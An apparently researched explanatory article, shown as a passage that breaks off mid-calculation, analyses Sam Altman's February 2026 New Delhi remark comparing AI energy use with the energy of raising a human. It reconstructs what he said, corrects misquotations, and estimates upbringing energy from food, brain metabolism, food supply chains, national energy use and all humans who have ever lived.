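# Sam Altman's comparison of AI training energy with the energy of raising a human

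## What Altman said in New Delhi and the terms needed to judge it

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. In an interview in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, he responded to complaints about the electricity used by artificial intelligence by saying that "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human". He said that a person needs about twenty years of living and eating to become clever, and that a great many earlier people had to live and learn first. He thought the right test was to compare the energy a trained AI model uses to answer a question with the energy a person uses to answer it. By that measure, he thought AI had probably already caught up with people.

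The complaints concern data centres, the large buildings full of computers on which models such as ChatGPT run. Data centres use a lot of electricity, and some of them also evaporate a lot of water to keep the machines cool. It is hard for outsiders to find out how much of either one chatbot conversation uses, because no law requires technology companies to publish the figures, as TechCrunch's *Sam Altman would like remind you that humans use a lot of energy, too* notes. Estimates of very uneven quality circulate instead, and two of them, one about water and one about phone batteries, came up in New Delhi.

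### The interview

Altman made the comparison at an Express Adda, one of a series of public conversations that the Indian Express newspaper group holds with prominent guests. Chitkara University (2026), the evening's academic partner, announced that Anant Goenka, the group's executive director, would interview him at the Leela Palace, a hotel in New Delhi. The newspaper's podcast edition, Express Audio's *Sam Altman Unfiltered* (2026), lasts fifty minutes and advertises forty rapid-fire questions. The widely reported comparison was one short answer among several dozen. The audience also asked questions, according to heise online's *Sam Altman: "Data centers in space are ridiculous"*, which adds that the Indian Express put the whole conversation on YouTube. An anonymous outline, Stellar Moments' *Sam Altman Unfiltered* (2026), places water and energy in a section on computing power, after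 Altman dismissed the idea of putting data centres in orbit and before he discussed China, surveillance and his quarrel with Elon Musk.

News outlets disagree about where Altman gave the answer. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage*, says he was onstage at the India AI Impact Summit, a large international meeting held that week. TechRound and Chitkara University say he spoke on the sidelines of the summit. The second description is more accurate, because the interview took place in a hotel and the summit's venue was Bharat Mandapam, a convention centre (NDTV, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman To Interact With IIT Delhi Students*). The confusion is understandable. Altman had argued for spreading AI widely at the summit the day before, as Rediff's *OpenAI CEO hails India's 'incredible' AI growth* (2026) reported, and NDTV counted even a session with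 students at a Delhi engineering college as part of the summit programme. Business Today (2026) dates the remarks to Saturday, but he made them on Friday, 20 February, and a clip of the answer was posted on X the next day.

### The exchange, in order

Altman first brought up the claim, common on social media, that each ChatGPT request uses 17 gallons of water (about 64 litres), and called it "totally insane". He said the worry about water "used to be true" when data centres used evaporative cooling, which removes heat by evaporating water, but he thought it no longer applied now that "we don't do that". But according to an industry count that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites, more than half of the world's data centres still use some form of evaporative cooling.

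After rejecting the complaint about water, Altman said it was fair to be concerned about energy, "not per query, but in total", because the world now uses so much AI. (A query is one request to a model together with its answer.) He concluded that the world needs to move very quickly towards "nuclear or wind and solar", so a summary in which he calls for nuclear power alone is wrong. Quiroz-Gutierrez places this concession slightly later, as the reply to a separate question about electricity. Business Today and TechCrunch both place it directly after the water answer, and Altman's wording suggests they are right, because "What is fair, though" contrasts the concern about energy with the complaint he had just rejected.

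Goenka then mentioned Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, and a figure for the energy one query uses, measured in phone charges. The reports again disagree, this time on the figure. TechCrunch gives it as one and a half iPhone charges per query. Business Today gives it as one charge, down from an earlier estimate of ten. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman's AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* refers to "multiple" charges, perhaps meaning the older estimate. The difference hardly matters for understanding Altman, because he rejected the whole range and said the true amount was "way, way, way less".

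Altman then complained more generally that people compare the energy needed to train an AI model with the energy a human needs "to do one inference query". *Training* is the computation that produces a model, before anyone uses it. *Inference* is the computation the finished model does each time it answers. Altman applied both words to people, so that growing up is a person's training and thinking about a question is a person's inference. His objection is that critics count the energy used in training for the AI but not for the human.

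Altman then said that training a human also takes a lot of energy. He said it takes "20 years of life", and all the food a person eats in that time, "before you get smart". Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that some of the audience laughed. Altman added that producing any one listener had also taken the evolution of the hundred billion people who have ever lived, who "learned not to get eaten by predators" and worked out how to do science.

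He then compared what he considered fair to compare, the energy ChatGPT uses to answer a question "once its model is trained" and the energy a human uses to answer the same question. He said AI has "probably" already caught up in energy efficiency, "measured that way". He gave no figure for either side and did not say what sort of question he had in mind.

Accounts differ on what Goenka had asked. Most say he asked about the energy of a single query, while heise online says he asked about training. In *Sam Altman Is Losing His Grip on Humanity* (2026), an essay reposted by the site Kritik Bakis, Atlantic staff writer Matteo Wong says the question covered both training and use. If most accounts are right, Altman brought up training himself, in reply to an argument that many people had made elsewhere but nobody in the room had just made.

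Wong writes that Altman made "an almost identical statement" to the magazine Forbes India at the same summit, which makes it hard to treat the New Delhi answer as a slip of the tongue. Wong doesn't quote the Forbes India version, so it can't be used to check the wording of the New Delhi answer or to tell whether Altman said "probably" both times. Wong also reports that Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had drawn a similar analogy about a week earlier, likening the training of models to human evolution and everyday learning.

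### What he did not say

Many people saw the remark in a shortened form that changed its meaning, so that Altman appears to be comparing AI training with human training. An account on X called Chief Nerd posted the clip under a written quotation that replaces his words about a human doing one inference query with an ellipsis. The quotation goes from his observation that people talk about the energy needed to train an AI model straight to his line about training a human. Tom's Hardware's *AI energy efficiency comparisons 'unfair' bleats Sam Altman* reproduces this version. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East prints the two parts together without the ellipsis.

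Altman brought up training a human only to remind critics that a human answer also has a long history of energy use behind it, so anyone who counts that history for one side should count it for the other. He never said in the exchange that producing a model takes less energy than raising a person. Outlook Business nevertheless ran the headline *Sam Altman argues AI training is energy-efficient*, which goes on to say that AI training beats twenty years of human learning.

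Two more articles misread the human side of Altman's comparison. The Mainstream's *Sam Altman defends AI energy use, compares ChatGPT efficiency to humans* has him comparing one ChatGPT answer with everything a twenty-year-old has consumed in a lifetime. Tom's Hardware has him including the energy of human evolution and concluding on that basis that AI has drawn level. His closing sentence leaves room for such readings, because he said "versus a human" without adding that the human, like the model, should count as already trained. But both readings would have him make the same mismatch he had just complained about, in reverse. They would also make his claim trivial, since a single chatbot answer obviously uses less energy than twenty years of meals, and he would not have needed to say "probably". Business Today reads the sentence in the natural way, as a comparison between a trained model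 and a trained person doing the same task, and this is the claim to test.

Altman also worded the claim cautiously. He said that AI had caught up with humans, which is weaker than saying it was ahead, and he hedged even that.

### Energy, power and the watt-hour

Testing the comparison requires a few units. *Energy* is the total amount used, and *power* is the rate of use, just as speed is the rate at which a car covers distance. Engineers measure power in watts. A *watt-hour* (Wh) is the energy that one watt of power delivers in an hour, so a 10-watt light bulb uses one watt-hour every six minutes. Data centre owners usually announce the size of their sites in watts, so calculating how much energy a data centre uses also requires knowing how long it runs.

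In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman put the average ChatGPT query at about 0.34 watt-hours (Wh) (quoted in Willison 2025, a software developer's blog). He compared this to running an oven for a little over a second, or an efficient light bulb for a couple of minutes. Both comparisons are about right. An oven that draws 1,000 watts uses 1,000 × 1.2 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 0.33 Wh in 1.2 seconds, and a 10-watt bulb uses 10 × 2 ÷ 60 ≈ 0.33 Wh in two minutes. The oven draws a hundred times as much power as the bulb, so it uses the same energy in a hundredth of the time. A full iPhone battery holds more than 10 Wh, so if Altman's average is anywhere near right, the number Goenka took from Gates is far too high.

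Larger amounts go up in steps of a thousand:

| Unit | Size | Roughly the energy used by |
|---|---|---|
| Kilowatt-hour (kWh) | 1,000 Wh | a 1,000-watt oven in one hour |
| Megawatt-hour (MWh) | 1,000 kWh | an average American home in five weeks |
| Gigawatt-hour (GWh) | 1,000 MWh | about 95 such homes in a year |
| Terawatt-hour (TWh) | 1,000 GWh | about 95,000 such homes in a year |

The energy used for a single AI answer is at the top of this scale, and the yearly demand of a whole country is at the bottom. A reader can easily be off by a factor of a thousand when converting between them.

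Food energy can also be measured in watt-hours. The calorie on a food label equals about 1.16 Wh, so a 100-calorie banana contains about 116 Wh. This common unit makes it possible to compare the energy used by a person and a machine numerically, whether or not the comparison is wise.

### Deciding what to count

Much of the disagreement over Altman's remark is about which energy uses to count, and people who agree on every measurement can still disagree about that. This choice is called the *system boundary*. Someone calculating the energy used by a drive to work may count only the petrol, or may add a share of the energy that went into making the car. Within a few sentences, Altman drew the boundary around the human in three places: around twenty years of food, then around the history of the species, and finally around the act of answering. Only the last supports his efficiency claim. Tom's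 Hardware objected to the widest boundary on the grounds that humans invented the computer. If the energy used by the hundred billion people who have ever lived counts toward a person's total, it also counts toward ChatGPT's.

A comparison also needs a *unit of comparison*, the piece of work for which one adds up each side's energy use. A bus burns more fuel per mile than a car, but a full bus burns less per passenger. Altman's unit was one answered question, which can take very different amounts of work. A person can name the capital of France in a second but may need an afternoon to sort out a tax return. The machine's work also varies widely, because a single request may now start an *agentic task*, a job in which the model takes many steps by itself and runs inference many times before it finishes. Whichever side uses less energy on the quick question may therefore not use less on the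 tax return.

That leaves the energy someone spends once, in advance. *Amortised energy* is a one-time energy cost divided by the number of answers or working hours it serves, in the way that a commuter divides the price of a season ticket by the number of journeys. With training included, the energy behind one answer is

energy per answer = (training energy ÷ number of answers) + inference energy per answer.

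Suppose training a model takes 10 GWh and the model goes on to give 100 billion answers. Training then adds 0.1 Wh to each answer. If the model gives only a billion answers, training adds 10 Wh to each, about thirty times Altman's figure for an average query. So one can tell little about the energy per answer from the size of a training run without knowing how much people use the model. The same formula works for a person, with the energy of an upbringing in place of training energy and a working life's output in place of the number of answers. The comparison Altman calls fair leaves out both training and upbringing and counts only the energy that the model and the person each use to answer a question.

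## The structure of Altman's argument

Shortly before he called that comparison fair, Altman had insisted that a person's upbringing does count. His answer contains two arguments with different conclusions. The *upbringing argument* is a complaint about critics:

1. Critics count the energy that went into training an AI model, but for a human they count only the energy of giving one answer.
2. The human could not have answered without about twenty years of food, or without the ancestors who survived and worked out science.
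3. Anyone who counts the energy of preparation on one side should count it on the other.
4. So the critics' comparison is unfair.

The *answer-only argument* is a claim about efficiency:

1. A fair comparison counts only the energy that a trained model and a trained person each use to answer the same question.
2. Counted that way, the model probably uses no more energy than the person.
3. So AI has probably caught up with people in energy efficiency.

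Someone could accept all of the upbringing argument and still think AI wasteful, because nothing in it shows whether AI or humans use less energy. The answer-only argument is relevant to that question, but it depends on a measurement that Altman didn't give.

Altman's answer-only test doesn't follow from his point about upbringing, though it is easy to hear the two as one argument. *Sam Altman's AI comments reveal a distinctly anti-human world view*, an opinion column in The Irish Times, omits the sentence about evolution from its quotation, which runs from the twenty years of food to "So the fair comparison is". The "so" makes the test sound like a conclusion from the point about upbringing. If it is unfair to count preparation on one side only, a critic can fix that by counting it on both sides or on neither. Altman counted it on neither and gave no reason. Futurism, a technology news site,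 attaches the efficiency claim to the passage on evolution, as Tom's Hardware does.

### How the verdicts can differ

It is equally even-handed to count preparation for both the AI and the human or for neither, but the two choices set different system boundaries and can change which one comes out as using less energy. The invented numbers below illustrate this. Each total is the amortised energy of preparation plus the energy of answering, in arbitrary units per answer.

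| Case | Model | Person | Less energy, answering only | Less energy, preparation included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model that few people use | 10 + 2 = 12 | 4 + 3 = 7 | Model | Person |
| A model that many people use | 0.1 + 2 = 2.1 | 4 + 3 = 7 | Model | Model |
| A popular model that works for a long time on each answer | 0.1 + 5 = 5.1 | 4 + 3 = 7 | Person | Model |

The training energy counted toward each use of a model can shrink almost without limit, because a company can run as many copies of a finished model as it has computers for, while a person's upbringing can be spread over only one working life. Counting preparation on both sides would therefore tend to favor a very popular model, and Altman may have left out a comparison that suited his argument better. That depends on the actual energy figures and on whether a person's upbringing should be counted at all.

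### Whether critics make the comparison Altman calls unfair

Altman said that people "always" compare the energy used to train a model with the energy a human uses to answer one question. He did not name anyone who makes this comparison, and Goenka's question was probably not an example of it.

The critics who replied to Altman don't make the mismatched comparison either. Matteo Wong, in the Atlantic essay that Kritik Bakis reposted, compares the brain with a finished model on simple queries, which is Altman's own test, and thinks the brain uses much less energy. *More Robotic Than the Robots* (2026), a post on the personal blog One Foot Tsunami, includes a sarcastic question about how training an AI would compare with raising a child to adulthood, so both sides of its comparison are preparation. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports forecasts for the whole industry and doesn't compare them with a human.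 Earlier critics may well have made the comparison Altman describes, for example by setting the brain's small power draw against the electricity used in a training run.

A writer who attributed the energy of an entire training run to one answer, but left out the energy of raising the human, would be making two mistakes. Altman complained only about the omission, which is the less serious mistake and a debatable one. Attributing the whole run to one answer is wrong because the same run serves every answer the model gives. Altman could have made that point without comparing training to raising a child.

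### Whether upbringing is additional energy

*Additional energy* is energy that people use only because they made a particular choice. It is the natural thing to count when making a decision. A driver deciding whether to give a friend a lift should count the fuel for the detour, and can ignore the fuel for the driving she would have done anyway.

Upbringing does badly on this test. If a girl grows up to be a tax adviser and her would-be clients ask ChatGPT instead, none of the food she ate as a child is saved. Her parents fed her because she was their child, and would have done so even if she had become a dancer or nobody had ever built a language model. One Foot Tsunami makes a related point, that "training humans" is "rather the point of our existence". A company trains a model to get answers from it, whereas answers to strangers' questions are at most one by-product of a childhood, and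 there is no obvious way to decide what share of twenty years of food to attribute to them.

For a company deciding whether to train a model, by contrast, the training energy is additional. Once the model exists, that energy is no longer additional, because answering one more question doesn't cause any more training. This is the reason Altman left out for his preferred test. The energy of training and upbringing has already been used, so it should not affect someone's choice between asking a model and asking a person.

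But the same reasoning is also a problem for the answer-only argument. The human body would use most of the energy it uses during an hour of work no matter what the person was doing, while the model's inference happens only because someone asked. Strictly counted, the saving on the human side comes mainly from equipment. A commenter on Slashdot, a technology news site, notes that the human is probably doing the work at a computer anyway. If a model finishes in a minute what would have kept a laptop and a monitor running all afternoon, that electricity is saved, provided the worker doesn't use the machine for something else.

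The best reply on Altman's behalf is that this way of counting covers only the short run. Society can change a good deal about the human population over fifty years, though almost nothing in an afternoon. A health ministry that expects a shortage of radiologists could pay for more medical training or for models that read scans. It would be odd to count the energy used to train the models but not the energy used to train the radiologists, since their extra years of study, with the lecture halls, teachers and heating, are additional in the same sense as a training run.

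That reply is sound as far as schooling goes, but it doesn't bring in the food. The students would have eaten in any other career. Their food becomes additional only if demand for skilled work changes how many people there are, for example because families have fewer children when machines do the work. A defender could answer that a society has to support its skilled workers somehow, and that it is reasonable to divide the whole cost of supporting them by the work they do. As a description of where a society's energy goes, that is legitimate. It doesn't show that the society would save the energy by using models instead. So what to count depends on the question:

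| Question | Count the model's training? | Count the person's upbringing? |
|---|---|---|
| Whom should I ask today? | No | No |
| Should a company train a new model? | Yes | No |
| Should a country rely on schools or on models for skilled work over the next fifty years? | Yes | Schooling yes, food only if the number of people changes |
| How much energy does it take to produce a skilled mind, by nature or by engineering? | Yes | Yes |

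Complaints about AI's electricity use mostly concern what companies should build, which is the subject of the second row. The upbringing argument is weakest there and strongest in the last row, which involves no decision. The columnist in The Irish Times fears that Altman's reasoning leads to asking why a society should allocate resources to people at all. That step requires treating people's upbringing as a use of resources that society could avoid by using machines.

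### The hundred billion ancestors

Altman's longer version includes human evolution in the human's energy total. There is reason to include the same history in ChatGPT's total, both because of the invention of the computer, which Tom's Hardware brought up, and because of the text that language models learn from. People wrote nearly all of that text, and they could write it because they had grown up, learned a language and inherited earlier people's discoveries.

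If *H* is the energy of all that history, the human's total is *H* plus upbringing plus answering, and the model's total is *H* plus training plus inference. Adding *H* to both sides leaves the difference between the totals unchanged but misleadingly pushes their ratio toward 1. With a large enough *H*, almost any machine would seem to have "caught up" with people. For example, if the totals without *H* were 7 and 12 and *H* is a billion, they become 1,000,000,007 and 1,000,000,012, and the two sides look equally efficient.

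One might even argue that the model's energy total should be larger than the person's, because it should include the energy used to raise everyone whose writing went into the training data. A defender of AI has a good answer, which is that those people would have grown up and written their books anyway. (Workers paid to write or grade training examples are an exception, at least for the hours they spend on it.) But the same reasoning removes the tax adviser's childhood meals from the human total, so a defender who uses it to leave out the writers' upbringing can't consistently count the adviser's.

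Wong objects to the evolution premise for a different reason. He argues that the real worry about AI is its contribution to climate change, and that the high level of carbon dioxide in the air comes from modern society and its combustion turbines, with little from the many generations who learned to avoid predators. Even if the energy of evolution belonged in the sum, it would be the wrong kind of energy to compare with that of a gas-fired power plant.

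### What counts as a person's training

The upbringing argument also assumes that we can identify which part of a human's history corresponds to a model's training. Altman offered both childhood and evolution, which differ greatly in scale. A week earlier, Dario Amodei had suggested that neither is quite right.

In the interview *Dario Amodei*, from 13 February 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put an objection to Amodei that Patel loosely attributed to the computer scientist Rich Sutton. The objection was that something that learned as humans do would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and computation to learn to use a spreadsheet. Amodei agreed that there is a puzzle, since models train on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and no human sees that many words. His explanation was that evolution has already connected the human brain's regions to one another and to the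 senses, whereas a language model starts as random numbers. He therefore placed training somewhere between human evolution and human learning, because it has to do some of the work of both. He placed what a model picks up within a single conversation between a person's long-term and short-term learning, and added that some human ways of learning have no exact counterpart in models.

Wong groups Amodei's remark with Altman's, but Amodei was talking about how much experience a learner needs, not how much energy. He was also explaining a weakness of the models. Applying his picture to energy makes the comparison with upbringing harder. Comparing a training run with twenty years of food leaves out the structure that the child inherited. Comparing it with the whole of evolution counts too much, and nobody has a principled way to pick a point in between.

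The range is enormous, as an earlier attempt to quantify it shows. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) tried to predict when AI would transform the economy by estimating how much computation it would take to train such a system. The report grew out of discussions with two advisers, one of them Amodei. It uses the human brain as a guide. The research group Epoch AI notes in its guide to the report that there is no single obvious way to measure how much computation went into "training" a brain, so Cotra tried several. Two of them match Altman's two versions. Both count floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic.

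The *lifetime anchor* is the computation a brain does while its owner grows up. Cotra assumed that a brain does about 10^15 operations per second and that a person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity:

10^15 FLOP per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP.

The *evolution anchor* is the computation done by all animals since the first nerve cells appeared, about 10^16 seconds ago. Most animals have been tiny, so Cotra took the average ancestor to be something like a nematode, a very small worm, doing about 10,000 operations per second, with about 10^21 of them alive at any time:

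10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP per second × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP.

The second figure is about 10^17 times the first. If each of Altman's hundred billion people did one lifetime's worth of computation, their total would be about 10^35 FLOP, which is between the two figures. This total is rough, because many of them died as infants and others lived well past 32.

These are amounts of computation, and they don't convert directly into energy, because a brain and a chip can use very different amounts of energy for the same number of operations. But Cotra drew an analogy that closely fits Altman's two arguments, in which the rate at which a brain computes is like the energy a living thing uses to run, and the computation of a whole lifetime is more like the energy needed to manufacture it. Paul Christiano, the other adviser, had briefly compared human inventions with their natural counterparts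 and found that the inventions tended to be about 10 to 1,000 times worse in energy use and about 1,000 to 100,000 times worse in the cost of manufacture. If AI followed that pattern, it would compare better with people on the energy used to answer a question than on the energy of training versus upbringing, unless it answered enough questions to make the training energy per answer small. The pattern comes from other technologies, so it is only a rough guide.

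Cotra doubted that either anchor was right. Models already needed far more experience than a child gets. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of reading, and AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, on 10,000 lifetimes' worth of experience. Evolution may also give babies a head start, such as a sense of what faces look like. According to Epoch AI, Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of 5% and the evolution anchor 10%, and put most of the rest on estimates based on how neural networks learn. The AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of the report, thought the right anchor for training lay between evolution and childhood, according to a summary titled *Bio Anchors*. Amodei later expressed a similar view to Patel.

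The energy needed to train a model also changes over time, unlike the length of a childhood. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the blogger Scott Alexander looks back at Cotra's forecast and finds its main assumptions largely right but its date for human-level AI about twenty years too late. The biggest error was in how fast training methods improve. Cotra had expected them to become about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 200%, so the computation needed to reach a given level of ability fell by roughly two-thirds a year. The computation available for training also grew about 3.6-fold a year over the same period, and companies used both gains to build more capable models rather than to save energy. The energy needed to train a model of fixed ability can therefore fall steeply while the energy used to train the newest model rises.

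## How much energy it takes to raise a person

Training methods improve from year to year, but a child's appetite stays much the same, so the energy in twenty years of food is fairly easy to estimate. Suppose someone eats 2,000 food-label calories a day from birth to the age of twenty. At 1.163 Wh each, that is 2,326 Wh a day, and twenty years contain 7,305 days:

2.326 kWh per day × 7,305 days ≈ 17,000 kWh = 17 MWh.

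A 100-watt light bulb left on for the whole twenty years would use roughly the same amount of energy. An average American home uses that much electricity in about nineteen months.

### Checking the figure against real children

The round figure of 2,000 calories a day is right for a child of about ten, but younger children need less and teenagers need more. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization publishes energy requirements for each year of age, worked out with the World Health Organization and the United Nations University. A boy needs 948 calories a day in his second year and 3,410 at seventeen. Girls need a little less at first and level off at about 2,500 in their mid-teens.

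The FAO based these requirements on measurements of 801 boys and 808 girls aged one to eighteen. In many of the studies, the children drank doubly labelled water, which contains rare forms of hydrogen and oxygen. Researchers used the rates at which the two left the body to calculate how much carbon dioxide each child produced, and from that how much energy the child used. Other studies estimated energy use from minute-by-minute heart rates. The FAO then added the energy that a growing body stores in new tissue.

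Multiplying each daily requirement by the days in a year and adding up the years from age one to eighteen gives 15.3 MWh for boys and 13.1 MWh for girls. Including the first year and ages eighteen and nineteen raises the totals to about 18.5 MWh for a man and 15.5 MWh for a woman, assuming that a baby needs about 700 calories a day and that people of eighteen and nineteen need as much as they did at seventeen. The average is 17 MWh, the same as the crude sum. Physical activity affects the total more than refining the arithmetic does. The FAO raises or lowers its requirements by 15% for very active or inactive children from the age of six, which changes the total by about 2 MWh.

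Hardly any of this energy ends up in the grown body. A boy gains about 59 kg between his first and eighteenth birthdays, and the FAO estimates that each gram of growth stores 2 calories. That is about 0.14 MWh, less than 1% of the energy he needs over those years. He uses the rest to stay alive and move, and nearly all of it leaves his body as heat.

British measurements broadly agree with the table. *Descriptive epidemiology of energy expenditure in the UK* (Brage, Lindsay and colleagues, 2020) used doubly labelled water to measure energy use in a sample from a national diet survey. Children aged four to seven used around a tenth more energy than the FAO figures, and those aged fourteen to sixteen around a tenth less, so the differences partly cancel over a whole childhood.

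Children also use a lot of energy for their size. *Daily energy expenditure through the human life course* (Pontzer et al., 2021) analysed measurements of people aged eight days to 95 years, adjusted for fat-free mass (everything in the body except fat). After this adjustment, a one-year-old uses about 50% more energy than an adult. The difference then shrinks slowly and disappears at about twenty. Altman probably chose twenty years as a round number, but it is close to the age at which a person's metabolism reaches the adult level. This doesn't add to the 17 MWh, because the FAO requirements already come from measurements of children.

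### The brain's share

Someone who thinks of upbringing as training might count only the brain's energy. An adult's brain uses nearly 20% of the body's energy, according to the review *Sexual and Metabolic Differences in Hippocampal Evolution*, but a child's brain uses a much larger share. In *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development*, Kuzawa and colleagues (2014) used existing brain scans to calculate how much glucose the brain uses as fuel from birth to adulthood. At its childhood peak, the brain's consumption equals 66% of the energy the body uses at rest and 43% of the child's daily energy requirement. A four-year-old needs about 1,300 calories a day, an average of 63 watts, so the brain uses about 27 watts.

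Kuzawa's team found that the brain's glucose use peaks at about age five, according to PsyPost, a psychology news site. Scientists used to think that the brain's demand on the body was greatest at birth, and the review still says that newborns' brains use more than half of their energy. The disagreement barely affects the total, since newborns eat so little.

The brain would use 3.4 MWh over the twenty years if it took 20% of a person's food energy throughout, and 7.3 MWh if it took 43%. The true figure is probably near the lower end, at around 4 MWh, because people eat most of their food in the later years, when the brain uses a smaller share of it.

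Altman's metaphor has some merit here. Kuzawa's team found that the body grows slowest when the brain needs the most energy, which supports the idea that humans have such long childhoods partly because their brains take so much energy to develop. The FAO's figures show the same slow period, with a boy gaining about 2 kg a year at five and almost 6 kg a year at fourteen. But 4 MWh is still too low for the energy it takes to raise a person, because a brain can't develop without a heart, lungs and gut to supply it, any more than a computer chip can train a model without a power supply and cooling.

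### The energy used to supply the food

The 17 MWh is the energy in the food itself, which plants originally captured from sunlight. Tractors, fertilizer plants, factories, lorries, refrigerators and cookers use further energy to get it to the table. In the United States this takes 13 units of mainly fossil energy for every unit of food, according to the Center for Sustainable Systems' *U.S. Food System Factsheet* (2026). An American upbringing would therefore need

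13 × 17 MWh ≈ 220 MWh.

National totals can be used to check this ratio. Americans used 11.9 quadrillion British thermal units (about 3,500 TWh) on food in 2012, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Households accounted for more than one-third of U.S. food-related energy use*. For a population of some 314 million, that is about 11 MWh per person per year, or 220 MWh over twenty years. The agreement is very close. But *Estimating energy consumption and GHG emissions in the US food supply chain* (2025) puts the total for 2016 at about 2,100 TWh, or about 130 MWh per person over twenty years. Without household use, which makes up over a third of the larger total, the two totals would nearly match.

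So 130 to 220 MWh is a fair range for an American, and most of that energy isn't used to grow crops. Worldwide, farming uses 15% of the energy in the food chain and making fertilizer and other inputs uses 5%, according to the Global Alliance for the Future of Food's *Food Systems Account for at Least 15% of All Fossil Fuels*. Processing and packaging account for 42%, and retail, consumption and water together account for 38%. The 2016 American study gives farms a larger share, 31%.

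### A share of everything a country uses

Children also need warm homes, schools, hospitals and roads. The widest boundary in common use counts all of these by assigning each person an equal share of the country's energy. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) lists energy supply per person in gigajoules (1 GJ is about 0.28 MWh). The last column below covers twenty years, with supply held at its 2025 level.

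| | Supply per person, 2025 | The same in MWh | Over twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 26.71 GJ | 7.4 MWh | about 150 MWh |
| World average | 72.93 GJ | 20.3 MWh | about 405 MWh |
| United States | 270.18 GJ | 75.1 MWh | about 1,500 MWh |

Raising a person in the United States thus takes about ten times as much energy as raising one in India, where Altman was speaking. By the higher estimates, supplying an American's food alone takes more energy than India uses per person for all purposes.

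Energy supply per person in India grew by 2.6% a year in the decade to 2025, so an Indian who is twenty now grew up on less than 150 MWh. But the Energy Institute counts only commercially traded fuels, which leaves out the firewood that poor households gather for cooking. National figures can also miss the energy used abroad to make imported goods, as Our World in Data points out, and that matters more for rich countries. Dividing a country's energy equally among its people is also a crude measure of any child's use, because it assigns a toddler the same share of the energy used by steelworks, air travel and the army as an adult.

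Some writers count only electricity, which gives another total. Carlos Baquero, a computer scientist at the University of Porto, estimated in *The Energy Footprint of Humans and Large Language Models*, published in Communications of the ACM, that a twenty-year-old raised in the United States has used close to 250 MWh of electricity, based on about 12.5 MWh per person per year. His figure for all forms of energy, close to 80 MWh a year, would give 1,600 MWh over the same period, so both totals can describe the same upbringing.

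The energy needed to raise a person therefore ranges from about 4 MWh for the brain alone to about 1,500 MWh for an American's full share of national energy use. These totals differ by a factor of nearly 400 because they include different things, and the broadest total is also high because Americans live in big houses and drive a lot. Very little of the difference comes from uncertain measurements, since scientists know how much children eat to within perhaps 15%.

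The total to use for Altman's remark is the 17 MWh of energy in food, because food was the only use of energy he named. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes him as saying "all of the food you eat", and a listener who checked the comparison would probably start with calories. The phrase he used just before, "20 years of life", could be read to include heating and transport as well.

### Why food calories and electricity are not interchangeable

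A watt-hour is the same amount of energy in a bowl of rice as in a battery, but the two are not equally useful, and it takes different amounts of fuel to supply them. Electricity can drive a motor or a computer chip directly. The chemical energy in rice can feed a person, but a power station that burned the rice would lose most of its energy as waste heat. The Energy Institute puts the average efficiency of power stations that run on heat at 41%. At that rate, burning all the food of a childhood would generate

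17 MWh × 0.41 ≈ 7 MWh of electricity.

Nobody would do this, and someone worried about fuel would ask the opposite question, which is how much electricity the fuel behind the food could have generated. For an American, taking the higher estimate, the answer is

220 MWh × 0.41 ≈ 90 MWh of electricity.

The same 17 MWh of food therefore corresponds to 7 MWh of electricity by one reasonable method and 90 MWh by another. Generating a data centre's electricity also takes fuel, and the amount depends on the source. A power station of average efficiency burns about 2.4 units of fuel for each unit of electricity, while the Energy Institute treats wind and solar power as 100% efficient. A comparison should either set food energy beside delivered electricity, with a warning, or trace both back to the fuel. Tracing back only one is misleading. A chart with a person's 220 MWh of fuel next to a data centre's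 electricity would make the person's energy use look about thirteen times larger than it would in a chart using the energy in the food.

Neither method measures harm to the climate. In the 2016 American study, farms used 31% of the food chain's energy but caused 70% of its greenhouse gas emissions, largely because of livestock. Cattle release methane even on a farm that runs on clean electricity.

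### Everyone who has ever lived

Altman's longer version brought in the hundred billion people who came before. His number is reasonable. PRB's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?*, by demographers at the Population Reference Bureau in Washington, puts the number of births since modern humans appeared at about 117 billion. If every one of those people had eaten 17 MWh of food, the total would be

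117 billion × 17 MWh ≈ 2 million TWh.

The world's total energy supply in 2025 was about 167,000 TWh, so the food eaten in all those childhoods would contain about twelve times as much energy.

This sum assumes that everyone lived to twenty, which is badly wrong. PRB thinks that life expectancy at birth was only about ten years for most of human history. The sum also leaves out everything that the survivors ate after twenty, although they too had to eat while they were working out how to do science. PRB's birth rates make it possible to correct both mistakes at once. If 80 babies are born each year for every 1,000 people, then each birth corresponds to 1,000 ÷ 80 = 12.5 years of somebody's life. Doing this for each period in PRB's table gives about 2 trillion years of human life in all, or about seventeen years per birth. At 2,000 calories a day, a year of food is 0.85 MWh, so

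2 trillion years × 0.85 MWh ≈ 1.7 million TWh.

The two errors nearly cancel, so the total stays close to 2 million TWh, but it is still very rough. The demographers call their count "part science and part art" and suspect it is somewhat low, because nobody knows how many people were alive before the year 1, when nearly half the births took place. A writer in Scientific American thinks 117 billion is far too small. The total also excludes the energy from all the wood people have burned and the energy used by humans' animal ancestors.

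Altman said that it took all these people "to produce you", but they also produced everyone else alive. Dividing 2 million TWh among today's 8 billion people gives about 250 MWh each, roughly fifteen times the energy in the food a person eats during childhood.

### Upbringing per hour of work

The 17 MWh can also be amortised over the work that a person goes on to do. Forty years of work, at fifty weeks a year and forty hours a week, make 80,000 hours:

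17,000,000 Wh ÷ 80,000 hours ≈ 210 Wh per hour.

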